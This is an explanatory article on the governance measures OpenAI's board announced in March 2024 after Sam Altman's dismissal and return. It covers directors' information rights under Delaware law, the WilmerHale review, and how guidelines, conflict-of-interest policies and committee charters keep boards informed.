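# OpenAI's March 2024 governance measures: guidelines, conflict-of-interest policy and board committees

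## How OpenAI's directors were informed before March 2024

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. A nonprofit controls it, and the nonprofit's directors have the final say over the business. On 8 March 2024 the board announced corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new board committees. The changes followed a crisis in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The directors who dismissed him complained that they could not reliably find out what was happening in the company.

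### A nonprofit board over a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that investors and employees could earn only a capped return, at most 100 times the stake for the first round of investors, and that anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost money as a result.

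*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms commonly take board seats along with their shares in start-ups and use them to influence strategy and the hiring and firing of managers. OpenAI's founders gave that role to a charity's board instead. Its directors were to judge the business by its effect on humanity, so they depended more than most directors on knowing what the company was building and how it tested it.

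Altman was OpenAI's chief executive and also sat on the board that supervised him. Two other executives, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were directors as well. In 2019 the board also had five outside directors, but several outsiders left in 2023. The last to leave was the former congressman Will Hurd, in July, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. The three remaining outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. With three of the six seats, the outsiders no longer had a majority and could dismiss Altman only if Brockman or Sutskever voted with them. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists a current board of Altman and ten independent directors.

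*Corporate governance guidelines* are a board's written rules for its work, such as which directors count as independent, how members prepare for meetings and how they contact managers. A *board committee* is a smaller group of directors that handles one subject, such as audit or safety. Under section 141(c) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board can give a committee most of its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws.

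A *conflict-of-interest policy* specifies when directors and officers must disclose outside interests and who then decides on the affected transaction. *Recusal* means that the conflicted person withdraws from the discussion or the vote. For example, Altman and Brockman did not vote on a proposed power deal with Helion, a fusion company in which both had a stake.

OpenAI had a conflict-of-interest rule from 2019. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in OpenAI LP, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The rule as published did not mention directors' stakes in other companies that sold to OpenAI or competed with it.

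State law only partly closes that gap. Section 144 of the Delaware Code, amended in 2025, shields a transaction in which a director or officer has an interest if the board knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith. It also shields a transaction that was fair to the corporation, so disclosure under this section is one way to protect a deal from challenge. A company that wants its executives to report every outside interest before any deal is proposed has to require that in its own policy.

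### What Delaware law already gave directors

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so section 220(d) of the Delaware Code gives its directors the right to examine its books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. If managers refuse, a director can apply to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the corporation must prove that the purpose is improper. Delaware Business Court Insider's *Court of Chancery Reaffirms Directors' Broad Books-And-Records Inspection Rights* (2019) treats it as settled law that directors' inspection right is broader than shareholders'.

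Lawsuits over directors' right to information are rare. *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2016 case, attributes this to the right being nearly unlimited. It also concludes from the case that directors should tailor their requests to what they really need rather than ask for "all communications".

That advice shows why the right to inspect documents was of limited use at OpenAI. Directors can use it to check something they already suspect, such as a problem with a contract, but they first need a reason to be suspicious. A director who has never heard of a product cannot ask for its launch plan, and one who has just received a reassuring account of a safety review has no particular reason to ask for the documents behind it.

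OpenAI's products came from the for-profit company, while the directors sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled it. Section 220 lets shareholders inspect a subsidiary's records under certain conditions, but its paragraph on directors mentions only the corporation's own records. Because the nonprofit controlled the company, the board acting together could presumably have required it to provide whatever the board wanted. A single director whose colleagues were reluctant may have found this harder.

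Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code also fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the corporation's records and on reports from its officers and employees. Few people would sit on a board without that protection, since no part-time director can check everything. But it covers only liability, and a director who believes an officer's inaccurate report is still misinformed.

The courts have added a duty to these rights. The leading case is *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 1996. Caremark was a health-care company that faced criminal charges over payments to physicians, and its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. A 1963 decision had held that directors need not run a "corporate system of espionage" without cause for suspicion. The judge in *Caremark* read that decision narrowly. He reasoned that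 directors cannot supervise a company without timely and relevant information, so they must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system adequate to bring them such information in the ordinary course of business.

He left the details of the system to the board's judgment. He accepted that senior officers or directors may sometimes be misled even under a well-designed system, and held that directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. The Caremark directors had not come close to such a failure. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the same test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006).

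The Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* made it clearer what such a failure looks like. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products led to a full recall and three deaths. A shareholder obtained the board's records and based a complaint largely on what was missing from them, an approach that *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) also stresses. The board had no committee that dealt with food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no procedure requiring managers to keep directors informed about it. Managers had passed on some favourable news, but important reports that were much less favourable never reached the directors.

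The directors replied that managers had briefed them regularly on operations and that the company had safety manuals and outside audits. The court did not think this was enough. Managers at every company touch on operations at board meetings, and here they had chosen what to mention. The board had to make its own effort to set up monitoring and reporting on a matter as central as whether the ice cream was safe to eat. The court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the directors were liable.

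It would have been difficult to bring a similar claim against OpenAI's directors. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) still describes a "daunting high hurdle" for plaintiffs who allege bad-faith oversight. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could sue, and policing a charity's directors falls mainly to state attorneys general. *Caremark* and *Marchand* also concerned companies in heavily regulated industries, whereas very little law in 2022 governed how an AI developer should test a chatbot. Courts have rejected shareholders' attempts to extend the doctrine to ordinary business risk, including the claims brought after Citigroup lost billions on subprime mortgages.

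*Marchand* is more useful here as a description of what an informed board has in place. A committee with a defined subject, a fixed schedule and a rule about what managers must report all leave managers less choice about what to tell the board. At OpenAI that choice mattered a great deal for products. *Caremark*'s examples of what a board must legally authorise include mergers, changes in capital structure and the appointment of the chief executive, but not product launches. OpenAI's board did vote on the multibillion-dollar agreements with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, but nothing in the general law obliged Altman to bring it a new chatbot.

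### The complaints against Altman

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. The statement from OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that he had hindered the directors' work by being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples. Toner supplied some in a podcast interview in May 2024. More came out in May 2026, when a federal court in Oakland, California, tried a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left its board in 2018. Toner testified by video, and Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, appeared in person.

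The best-known complaint concerns the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said, as Fortune (2024) reported. Zilis told the court essentially the same thing, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk, but there is little dispute on this point. The online essay *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* finds that Altman appears to accept Toner's statement. He explained that the company had released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview.

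That explanation is plausible, as hardly anyone foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. It also shows the weakness of letting managers decide what to tell the board. If they report only the launches they expect to matter, the board will hear late about the ones that surprise everyone. Local News Matters reported from the trial that Toner was also concerned that the board "did not know about it beforehand" when GPT-4 came out in 2023. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she said.

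Toner's complaint about safety is more serious and harder to check. She said that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, "it was basically impossible" to know how well they worked, she said in remarks quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Her testimony gave an example involving the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed potentially risky models before release. In November 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, came out without such a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

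OpenAI responded to the podcast by saying it was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". It pointed to an outside law firm's review, which had found that worries about product safety were not the reason for Altman's dismissal. That finding concerns the board's motives and does not settle whether what Altman told the directors about the safety processes was accurate. The public evidence on that question is mostly Toner's own account. She also said that the Deployment Safety Board's procedures had become "less slapdash" during her time as a director.

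Toner also complained about Altman's outside interests, citing the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund under the company's name. Altman legally owned the fund, and she said he did not tell the board this while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI has said it put the fund in his name as a quick, temporary arrangement. Altman has also defended his honesty more generally. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court in May 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

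Directors other than Altman also had potential conflicts of interest. Zilis had agreed with Musk not to reveal that he was the father of her children, and she told Altman and Brockman in July 2022 only because a news outlet was about to publish the story. According to Brockman's testimony, which Luciano-Adams also reports, other directors wanted her to leave, but he and Altman voted to let her stay and trusted her to manage the conflict. D'Angelo was building Poe, an AI chat platform, while he sat on OpenAI's board, which Loeber considers a significant conflict.

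Under *Caremark*, the directors who made these complaints were themselves responsible, as board members, for setting up a reporting system. The board had the authority to demand advance notice of launches or to send someone other than Altman to check on safety reviews. It is less clear whether the directors could have used that authority, since half of the final board worked for the company and, by Toner's account, "resistance to board oversight" was one of the reasons for dismissing Altman.

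### Altman's return and the promise of a review

The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned, as Fan and Nguyen recount. The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November.

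Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Of the six people who had been directors on the morning of 17 November, only D'Angelo remained. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair of the new board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. The three directors who left had complained most about not being informed, or had at least voted on that ground, and they were gone before anyone had examined their complaints.

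In messages that OpenAI published at the end of November 2023, Taylor promised a larger board, a better governance structure and an independent committee to oversee a review of what had happened. The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers. On 8 December Taylor announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale to carry out the review. Gizmodo reported that month, before the review was over, that the board was now to receive monthly documentation from OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies the dangers of the company's most advanced models.

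## The WilmerHale review and the March 2024 announcement

The review took three months. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings in the same announcement as the new governance measures. According to the summary, WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors and their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They examined management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board and others they found themselves.

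### Who heard the findings

WilmerHale briefed the special committee, Taylor and Summers, several times. In The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, calls them directors whom Altman had helped to install. Taylor and Summers have pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. Both accounts can be true, since the seats were part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. WilmerHale had interviewed him, but he felt too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

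WilmerHale apparently never wrote a report. Farrow said he and Marantz had confirmed that the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings, and Tech Brew, summarising their article in April 2026, also noted that there was no written report. According to Farrow, the departing directors had demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving, and many legal experts he spoke to thought it extraordinary that nothing was on paper. He said WilmerHale had also investigated the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom, and that the public could read hundreds of pages about each.

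Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such findings quiet. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, written during the review, named a written report as one of the main open questions. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told the outlet that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects the problems they find, and that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest. That explains why OpenAI would not publish a report, but it is a weaker reason for not giving one to the directors. Privilege would normally cover a confidential report too, although a document is easier to leak than a conversation.

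Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who joined the board after the briefing had also received it. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie, and according to Farrow some directors have said that the later briefing should have taken place. Farrow allowed that Altman may have been misinformed. If the unnamed source is right, the directors who joined in March 2024 began supervising Altman without hearing what investigators had learned about his dealings with their predecessors. Their right to inspect company records would have been little help, because there was no report to request, only the thousands of documents behind the review.

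Summers resigned from the board in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). After that, Taylor may have been the only director who had heard WilmerHale's findings firsthand.

Outsiders have learned more from the Musk lawsuit than from the review. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). Sutskever gave a deposition three months later, and several former directors testified at the trial in May 2026.

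### What WilmerHale found

The published summary gives a single cause for the dismissal, "a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman". WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which had faulted Altman's candour, accurately recounted the board's decision and reasons. So the directors did believe Altman had not been open with them, and dismissed him for that reason. The summary does not settle whether they were right to believe it.

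It also does not explain what had destroyed their trust, as Gerut (2024) noted that day in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Toner described one episode in her podcast interview that May. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of Anthropic, a rival AI company. In remarks quoted by Fortune, she said Altman was furious and began lying to other directors to get her off the board. By her account, the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him.

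McCauley's testimony at the 2026 trial was broader. She said the directors had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She and Toner both voted for the dismissal and have an interest in defending it, but their accounts are consistent with WilmerHale's findings.

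WilmerHale found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it told investors, customers or partners. This does not contradict Toner's complaint about safety information, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misdescribes a safety review even if they do not think the product is dangerous.

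The summary is much more specific about the old board's mistakes. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without giving important stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They expected his removal to ease problems with the company's management and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

Sutskever's deposition largely bears this out. He had compiled a 52-page memo about Altman at the outside directors' request, and he said that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. In a section on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, he alleged that Altman had misreported the opinion of another executive, Jason Kwon, but he had not asked Kwon about it. He also suggested colleagues the directors might talk to, but he recalled no discussion of whether to do so. He called the process rushed and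 blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such cases.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct that does not oblige a board to remove a chief executive may still justify removal, and WilmerHale accepted that the choice was the board's to make. Gerut therefore goes too far in reading the review as a finding that the board should not have dismissed Altman.

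David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, set a stricter standard as an expert witness at the 2026 trial. He was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. He said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, and that it is unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion depended on facts that they still had to prove. But he addressed what a nonprofit's directors are entitled to hear from the person they supervise, which the WilmerHale summary does not cover.

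Taylor went slightly further than the summary when he spoke to reporters on 8 March. He said trust had broken down between the old board and both "Sam and Greg", whereas the summary mentions only Altman. He also said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Good faith is a stronger endorsement than "broad discretion", because a board can stay within its powers and still act for bad reasons.

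### What the board announced

The special committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's and Brockman's return, and the board declared its full confidence in both. Altman regained his board seat. Gerut reported that Brockman would also rejoin the board, but the announcement did not give him a seat.

The board also elected three new directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer. Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel and president of Sony Entertainment. Before that, she had advised Bill and Hillary Clinton as a partner at a Washington law firm. In 2024 she chaired the governance committee of the space company Intuitive Machines. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had previously run the Facebook app.

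These additions brought the board to seven members, of whom only Altman worked for OpenAI. Unlike the three outsiders of November 2023, the outside directors could easily outvote management if they wanted a document or a briefing. This majority was probably the most tangible change of the day, although the board did not list it among its four governance improvements.

The board spent only about fifty words on those four improvements.

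| Measure | Details given | Details missing |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate governance guidelines | The board was adopting a new set | The text and the subjects it covered |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | The board was strengthening it | The text, the changes, and who would decide on a conflict |
| Whistleblower hotline | Anonymous, and open to all employees and contractors | Who would run it and who would receive the reports |
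| New board committees | One would be a Mission and Strategy committee, to focus on carrying out and advancing OpenAI's core mission | The other committees' names, and the members, powers and meeting schedules of all of them |

The board set no deadlines and announced no requirement that managers tell directors about a product before its launch or give them the results of safety reviews. The unpublished guidelines may have contained such rules, but nobody outside the company could check. One can guess some of the committees' members, since the board had only six directors other than Altman to fill the seats. The board also said that the enlarged group would prioritize further work on its governance procedures, so it may have regarded the list as a start.

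Tong and Tiwary reported for Reuters that the board gave few details about the improvements. They compared this with the old board's failure to explain its November decision, which had fed speculation about misconduct by Altman and hidden dangers in the technology. Altman and the company denied any misconduct. The new board had more time and faced no emergency, but its account of how it would supervise the company was hardly longer.

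### How well the measures fit the problems

The board did not say that WilmerHale recommended any of the four measures, and the published summary of the review contains no recommendations. One can therefore only check which of the known problems the measures could have solved.

The conflict-of-interest policy has the clearest target, Altman's outside interests. Oddly, the published findings do not mention those interests, either as a reason for the dismissal or as one that WilmerHale had ruled out. Later reporting suggests that they did matter to the old board. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article reporting that the directors had asked him to step down partly because they knew so little about his personal investments that they could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The policy would help most with this kind of problem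 if it required executives to list their holdings before a deal came up.

Nobody could tell in March 2024 whether the stronger policy did this. The House letter, sent more than two years after the announcement, says that the new board had created an audit committee to review possible conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman, but that OpenAI had disclosed no details. In the letter, the congressional committee asks for every current and previous version of OpenAI's conflict policies since 2015.

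The policy would also apply to the directors. Robison (2024) reported in February 2024 that Taylor, who ran an AI start-up called Sierra, had promised to recuse himself whenever its business might overlap with OpenAI's. The promise left open who would decide whether an overlap existed. A strengthened policy could give that decision to someone other than Taylor, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether this one did.

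The complaint about ChatGPT's launch has no equally obvious remedy among the four measures. The guidelines could have required managers to notify the board of launches, and the Mission and Strategy committee could have asked to see launch plans, but the board announced neither. "Implementation and advancement of the core mission" is broad enough to include almost any product, but a committee could also spend all year on long-term strategy under that heading and never look at a release. The Blue Bell case suggests that a fixed schedule for discussing releases and a rule about what managers must report would have been more useful.

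The same is true of the complaint about safety processes. Nothing on the list mentioned safety. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that the board did not announce a safety committee until the end of May. Of the March 2024 measures, the hotline was the most likely to help, because people who had carried out a safety review could use it to give directors a second account of that review.

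Sutskever's experience shows why such a channel was needed. He sent his memo to the outside directors in a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever was chief scientist and a director himself, so a junior safety researcher would presumably have been even more cautious. But a hotline solves this problem only if the reports reach independent directors, and the board did not say where they would go.

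A direct remedy for the old board's haste would be a procedure for removing a chief executive, with an inquiry, a hearing and a plan for informing staff and investors. The guidelines may have included one. The choice of directors is a more visible response. If Sutskever was right that the board rushed because it was inexperienced, it made sense to appoint people who had led large organisations and sat on several corporate boards. OpenAI emphasised their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation.

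Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, told the court in 2026 that she had worried that the new board members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced. Directors with a corporate background are likely to know how to run a committee and when to call in lawyers, but they may find it harder to notice when an account of a safety test leaves out something important. On balance, the March 2024 measures were better suited to preventing another chaotic dismissal and policing conflicts of interest than to keeping directors informed about launches and safety reviews.

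### The exchange in The Economist

The old board's dispute with Altman resurfaced on 26 May 2024, when Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI's structure could be a model for responsible AI development, but their experience had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They called for government regulation. The Decoder reported that they also accused Altman of undermining the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, and of fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

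Toner and McCauley's argument challenges the March measures even where it concerns older events. The new guidelines, policy and committees were self-governance, since the board wrote them and could change them or decide not to enforce them. If they are right about the pressure of profit, better internal rules would help only while directors were willing to use them against a very successful chief executive. Toner and McCauley thought directors could not be relied on to do this, and that someone outside the company therefore had to have power over it.

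Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist four days later. They rejected the two women's account of events and relied heavily on WilmerHale's review, to which they said both women had given ample input. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation, as Kachwala noted, and said that OpenAI had discussed it with governments. They also said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) also quoted that phrase.

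This was the new directors' first public testimony about what they were being told, and it deserves some weight because Taylor and Summers were in a position to know. But it covers six months in which Altman had good reason to be careful with a board that had just been investigating him, and it cannot show how he treated their predecessors. Directors also often don't know what they haven't been told. Toner and her colleagues might have called Altman forthcoming too, on the day before ChatGPT came out. Taylor and Summers vouched for Altman's openness, but a good reporting system should work even when the chief executive is not open.

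In their reply, Taylor and Summers also stretched WilmerHale's findings a little. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated" Altman's replacement. According to the published summary, WilmerHale found only that concerns about product safety had not motivated the old board. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, granted that some of the reply was true but was unsure whether it had been written in good faith. Carelessness would also explain the discrepancy, and without a written report outsiders could not compare the reply with what WilmerHale had told Taylor and Summers.

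Taylor and Summers pointed out that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been available for more than eight months when ChatGPT launched. This is a fair reason to think the launch posed little new danger, but Toner had complained that nobody told the directors about it.

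## What guidelines, conflict policies and committees can tell a director

OpenAI has not published the texts of the measures it announced in March 2024, apart from a few details in later tax filings and agreements with state attorneys general. Other organisations publish similar documents, and stock exchange rules and a government template show what these normally contain. The wording discussed here comes from those benchmarks, not from OpenAI, whose own rules may be stricter or looser.

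### Guidelines

The usual model for corporate governance guidelines in the United States is rule 303A.09 of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which obliges listed companies to adopt guidelines and post them online. The exchange introduced it in 2003, after the collapse of Enron, whose board had met only five times a year for an hour or two. O'Hare (2022), in *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, quotes the seven subjects that the guidelines must address:

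- who qualifies as a director
- what directors must do, including attending meetings and reading the papers beforehand
- directors' access to management and, where necessary, to independent advisers
- directors' pay
- their orientation and continuing education
- the succession of the chief executive
- a yearly evaluation of the board by itself

The exchange let each board decide the content. In O'Hare's reading, a board that does not evaluate itself every year can comply by disclosing this, without explaining why.

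O'Hare also read the guidelines of 50 of the largest US public companies, which ran from four to eighteen pages. Nearly all gave directors access to managers and outside advisers, and nearly all specified who sets the board's agenda. About three quarters provided for sending directors their papers before meetings, and all but two provided for *executive sessions*, which are meetings of directors without the company's executives. About half did not cover the board's role in overseeing risk.

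Google's parent company, Alphabet, trades on Nasdaq, which does not require guidelines, but its board has adopted some. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, last revised in January 2026, give directors access to "management and employees as needed to fulfill their duties", so a director could speak to the engineer who ran a test as well as to the executive who summarised it. The board and its committees can hire lawyers and other experts at the company's expense without asking management. The board holds at least four regular meetings a year, and the independent directors meet alone at each one. Microsoft also sets aside time for this at each quarterly meeting.

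Delaware law already lets directors inspect records, so a clause like Alphabet's mainly adds access to people, and a director still has to know whom to ask. Executive sessions let directors compare their doubts without the chief executive listening, but they learn nothing new unless one of them has already heard something the others haven't. Alphabet's board also encourages management to bring in managers who have worked on the matter under discussion, but management chooses which ones.

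Directors receive the agenda and the advance papers without having to ask. But managers usually write the papers, and a chair who sets the agenda can include only subjects they know about.

### The conflict-of-interest policy

The Internal Revenue Service, or IRS, the US tax authority, includes a sample conflict-of-interest policy in its instructions for nonprofits that apply for tax exemption. Nonprofits are free to use a different one. In IRS's *Form 1023*, a page about the policy's purpose, the agency recommends having such procedures as "protection against charges of impropriety". The sample works as follows:

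1. A director or senior officer with a financial interest in a proposed deal discloses it to the directors who are considering the deal.
2. That person leaves the meeting, and the remaining directors decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict.
3. The person may return to make a presentation about the deal, but leaves again before the discussion and the vote.
4. If appropriate, the chair appoints a disinterested person or committee to investigate alternatives.
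5. The board works out whether it could reasonably get a better deal from someone without a conflict. If it could not, the disinterested directors decide by majority vote whether the deal is fair, reasonable and in the organisation's best interest.
6. The minutes record who disclosed what, whether the board found a conflict, who was present, which alternatives they discussed and how they voted.
7. Every year, each director and senior officer signs a statement that they have read the policy, understand it and agree to comply with it.

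The definition of a financial interest covers ownership, investment and pay, whether direct or through a business or family member, and includes interests in companies with which the organisation is still negotiating. Once a person discloses an interest, the directors decide whether it is a conflict, so that person no longer judges the matter alone.

Each person who signs the yearly statement promises to follow the policy but does not list any holdings. A policy copied from the IRS sample would therefore not have given OpenAI's old board the overview of Altman's investments that it reportedly lacked. The directors would have heard about each investment only when a deal came up and Altman disclosed it.

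The duty to disclose is also narrow. Under the sample policy, the interested person must disclose that the interest exists and then gets "the opportunity" to disclose the material facts. Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023*, a guide for grantmakers, summarises this more broadly, as a duty to disclose the conflict and all material facts. Directors working under the sample's wording should ask about the size of a stake, because it doesn't clearly oblige the person to volunteer the figure.

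The IRS's sample policy covers deals between the interested person's company and "the Organization", meaning the nonprofit, but OpenAI's for-profit company does most of the buying. The sample has an optional clause for hospitals that treats a person with an interest in one part of a health care system as having an interest in every part. A nonprofit that runs its business through a subsidiary would need a similar clause.

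The Council on Foundations also points out that not every conflict is financial, since personal or political ties can divide loyalties too. Zilis's relationship with Musk was such a tie. Likewise, a director who runs a competitor that has no dealings with the organisation has nothing to disclose under the sample's definition.

Even full disclosure helps only if the directors understand the deal. Critics faulted Enron's board for allowing executives' self-dealing, and an internal investigation quoted by O'Hare found that many directors had not understood the rationale for the transactions or their risks.

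### Committee charters

A *charter* is a committee's written mandate. NYSE rules require one for the audit, executive pay and director nomination committees. Each charter must set out the committee's purpose and responsibilities and provide for a yearly evaluation of the committee's performance. For the pay and nomination committees, it should also cover how members join and leave, whether the committee can delegate work to a subcommittee, and how it reports to the board.

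A committee has only the powers that the board gives it. According to Microsoft's *Board Committees*, each committee carries out the duties the board has assigned to it, within the company's bylaws and the committee's charter. A committee may be able to decide some matters and only advise on others. Under the NYSE rules, the pay committee sets the chief executive's pay, alone or with the other independent directors, but only makes recommendations about other executives' pay. A committee that can only advise may still learn a great deal if managers have to bring it information.

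The audit committee is the best model for this. It has at least three members, all independent of management. It must meet periodically and separately with managers, internal auditors and outside auditors, because the exchange believes separate sessions may reveal more problems than joint ones. It must also ask the outside auditors about any restrictions on their access to information and any significant disagreements with management. A federal rule also requires a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' complaints about accounting. The committee therefore has several sources of information besides the executives whose work it oversees.

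The exchange's rules contain nothing comparable for product safety. They require the audit committee to discuss the company's policies on risk, but the chief executive and senior managers are responsible for assessing and managing it. An AI company could choose to copy the audit arrangement by having a committee meet its model testers without their managers present and ask whether they had enough time and access.

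Some committee duties begin only when someone discloses information. Under Alphabet's *Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee* charter, the committee evaluates a director "who notifies the Board of a change in job responsibilities". The clause doesn't call for an evaluation if the director doesn't report the change.

Committees can also concentrate knowledge in a few people. The NYSE rules require the audit committee to report regularly to the full board, but these reports are summaries, and whoever writes them decides what to include. Alphabet lets every director attend any committee meeting, which is a simple remedy for directors who have time to attend.

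### Four questions for any such measure

Four questions help to judge whether a rule will actually inform directors:

- Who must start the flow of information?
- How early must they do it?
- Who can check what they report?
- What follows if nobody reports?

The benchmark documents give quite different answers.

| Document | Who starts | How early | Who can check | If nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
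| Guidelines with access rights and executive sessions | A director who asks, or whoever sets the agenda | Usually at the next meeting | Any director, by questioning staff or with the help of advisers | Often unclear, since most guidelines do not settle whether they bind the board |
| IRS sample conflict policy | The person with the interest | Before the directors vote on the deal | The disinterested directors, and an investigator if the chair appoints one | The board can investigate and discipline the person, but only once it suspects something |
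| Audit committee charter under NYSE rules | The committee, through its regular meetings | On a schedule, such as every quarter for the accounts | Internal and outside auditors | The missing accounts or report are obvious at the next meeting |

The audit committee works well because managers have to present the accounts every quarter, whether or not they think there is anything interesting in them. Product launches and private investments do not happen on a fixed schedule, so a rule about them has to specify which events trigger a report. Somebody then has to decide whether a particular launch or investment counts.

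### A launch that managers consider minor

A hypothetical AI company already sells business customers access to a language model. A small team plans to put the same model on a free public website as an experiment and expects a few thousand visitors. The site will open in three weeks, and the board next meets in five. The company's guidelines resemble Alphabet's, and its product committee's charter requires the committee to review significant launches.

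The team tells the head of products about the website it plans to open. The head of products sees no reason to inform the committee, because the model is not new and customers have used it for months without trouble. The chief executive, who discusses the agenda with the chair, does not mention the website either. Directors may question any employee, but they have no reason to question this team. The independent directors do not discuss the website in their private session because none of them has heard of it. They learn about it from the news, after it attracts a million users in its first week.

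Nobody in this story broke a rule. The charter required the committee to review significant launches, but in practice the head of products decided which launches were significant. That decision may have been reasonable given the available evidence.

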